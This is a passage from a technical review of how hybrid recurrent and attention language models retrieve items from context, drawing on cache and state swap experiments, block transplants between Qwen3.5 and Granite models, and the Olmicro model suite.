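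Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, seem at first to contradict this result. They had Qwen3.5-4B or Falcon-H1-3B process a context, kept only the attention caches or only the recurrent states, and then asked a question. The models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their usual accuracy at retrieving exact items when they had only the caches, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had only the recurrent states.

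The results differ because Afendulev and colleagues intervened before the question, so the recurrent layers could still process it and identify the key to look up, whereas Zeng and colleagues copied states after the question. In both experiments, the dictionary's values come from the cache. Models with only recurrent layers can retrieve some items, so the recurrent states' failure to supply the values reflects how these hybrids divide retrieval between their recurrent and softmax layers.

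The recurrent states preserved the language of the reply. After being told to answer only in French, models with only the recurrent states kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy at following the instruction, while models with only the caches kept about 1 per cent. The cache-only models could still name French as the requested language, but they did so in English.

The clearest result came from an experiment in which the researchers took two contexts with different dictionaries and language instructions, and combined the caches from one with the recurrent states from the other. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer contained the dictionary value from the context that supplied the caches, in the language set by the context that supplied the states. The caches and states both came from normal runs, so missing memory cannot explain the result.

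The reply language is a promising variable for the slow-manifold test proposed earlier for sentiment, because it has few possible values, should persist for a whole reply and has an easily measured effect. However, the swap exchanged the states of every recurrent layer, so it does not show which directions store the language or how fast they decay.

With only the recurrent states, the models also tended to wrongly accept "sleep" as a word from a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", though they rarely accepted unrelated words. Overlapping keys could produce this error, because a query for "sleep" would retrieve part of what the layer stored for similar words.

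### Moving the Address block between models

Zeng and colleagues also moved Address blocks between Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0-H, which uses Mamba-2. They left all the trained weights unchanged but fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations. The table gives the receiving model's accuracy.

| Block from → receiving model | Without a block | Linear map instead | With the other model's block |
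|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The last direction worked poorly. The researchers tested it with Qwen3.5-9B cut off after layer 19 so that later layers could not compensate. The intact model scored 0.75 under the same conditions. Granite 4.0-7B uses two Address blocks with a softmax layer between them, and the transferred version omitted that layer. Transplanting only the outputs, without changing the block, still succeeded in 83% of cases in this direction.

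The transfer shows that both update rules can perform the Address block's task, but it would be stronger evidence of shared dynamics if the task were harder. Many recurrent layers could probably carry one word across a few tokens, since this requires neither the delta rule's corrections nor a particular set of eigenvalues.

### More than one Address block in larger models

The pattern changes with size. The figures below for six Qwen3.5 models are apparently averages over the three prompt formats:

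| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy without them | Answer changed by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In the models with up to 9 billion parameters, one Address block guides three readers, because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, different Address blocks guide different readers, and transplanting a single block does not change the answer.

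Size alone does not explain how much a model depends on its Address blocks. The 27B model answers perfectly without them, while the 35B model mostly fails. The two models also differ in design, since the 35B model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. An Address block can control the answer when it is present even if the model can answer without it. In the 9B model, the recurrent blocks after the Address block carry a weaker signal about the requested key, which is enough for the later readers when the stronger signal is gone.

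### How the two accounts fit together

Bick and colleagues disabled the lookup, so the model failed whatever the query was. Zeng and colleagues changed only the query, so the model retrieved a different entry. The results are compatible, because in these hybrids softmax attention retrieves the value and recurrent layers help specify which value to retrieve. But no model has undergone both sets of tests, since Bick and colleagues used Zamba2 and Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3.5 and Granite.

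Gathering is harder to match between the two accounts. Zeng and colleagues compare their Encode block to a Gather head, but a token-by-token map, which cannot combine "mango" with "wood", can replace that block. Some other part of the model must therefore link each key to its value. Removing any one of the blocks between Encode and Address lowered the reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to between 0.53 and 0.73, so several layers may share this work.

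The dictionary task is synthetic, with eight one-word keys, a fixed question format and an answer that copies a single word from the prompt. This made the transplants precise, but questions in ordinary text may paraphrase the key or require several lookups. The task also does not test reasoning that connects several facts, which MiniMax reported as a weakness of its hybrids.

The Aggregate heads in Llama and Zamba2 suggest that the lookup works similarly in transformers and hybrids, but the Address results explain only how a query forms in a hybrid. A pure transformer has no recurrent layers to carry the requested key to the last token, so earlier attention heads must bring it there from the question or from the start of the answer. Researchers could transplant the outputs of those heads at the last token, as Zeng and colleagues did with the Address block. Replacing the cached keys and values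 of the question's tokens would be the closest equivalent to copying a recurrent state.

### Controlled comparisons with Olmicro

Most comparisons between recurrent models and transformers involve models that also differ in training data, size or design. Even Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 based on its transformer Olmo 3 7B, has 30 heads per layer instead of 32 and a narrower residual stream.

Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, gives researchers better material for such comparisons. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with one recipe. The release includes the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most saved every 1,000 training steps. Researchers could use the checkpoints to find when an Address block begins to control the answer, and whether heads learn slow gates before or after that. Early checkpoints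 would also help distinguish learned time constants from those set by the initial weights.

All five models are hybrids, so the suite has no softmax-only model for comparison. Researchers can train one, and a recurrent-only version, on the same data with the same code. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so training several versions with multiple random seeds is practical. If the versions differed only in their layer types, a difference in how they form queries would be much easier to attribute to the architecture.

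Comparisons across the five sizes need more care because the larger models were also trained on more text, with pretraining ranging from 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens. Comparing checkpoints at equal token counts would reduce this problem, but the models would then be at different stages of their training schedules. The largest model in the suite is also well below the size at which Qwen3.5 began to use several Address blocks.
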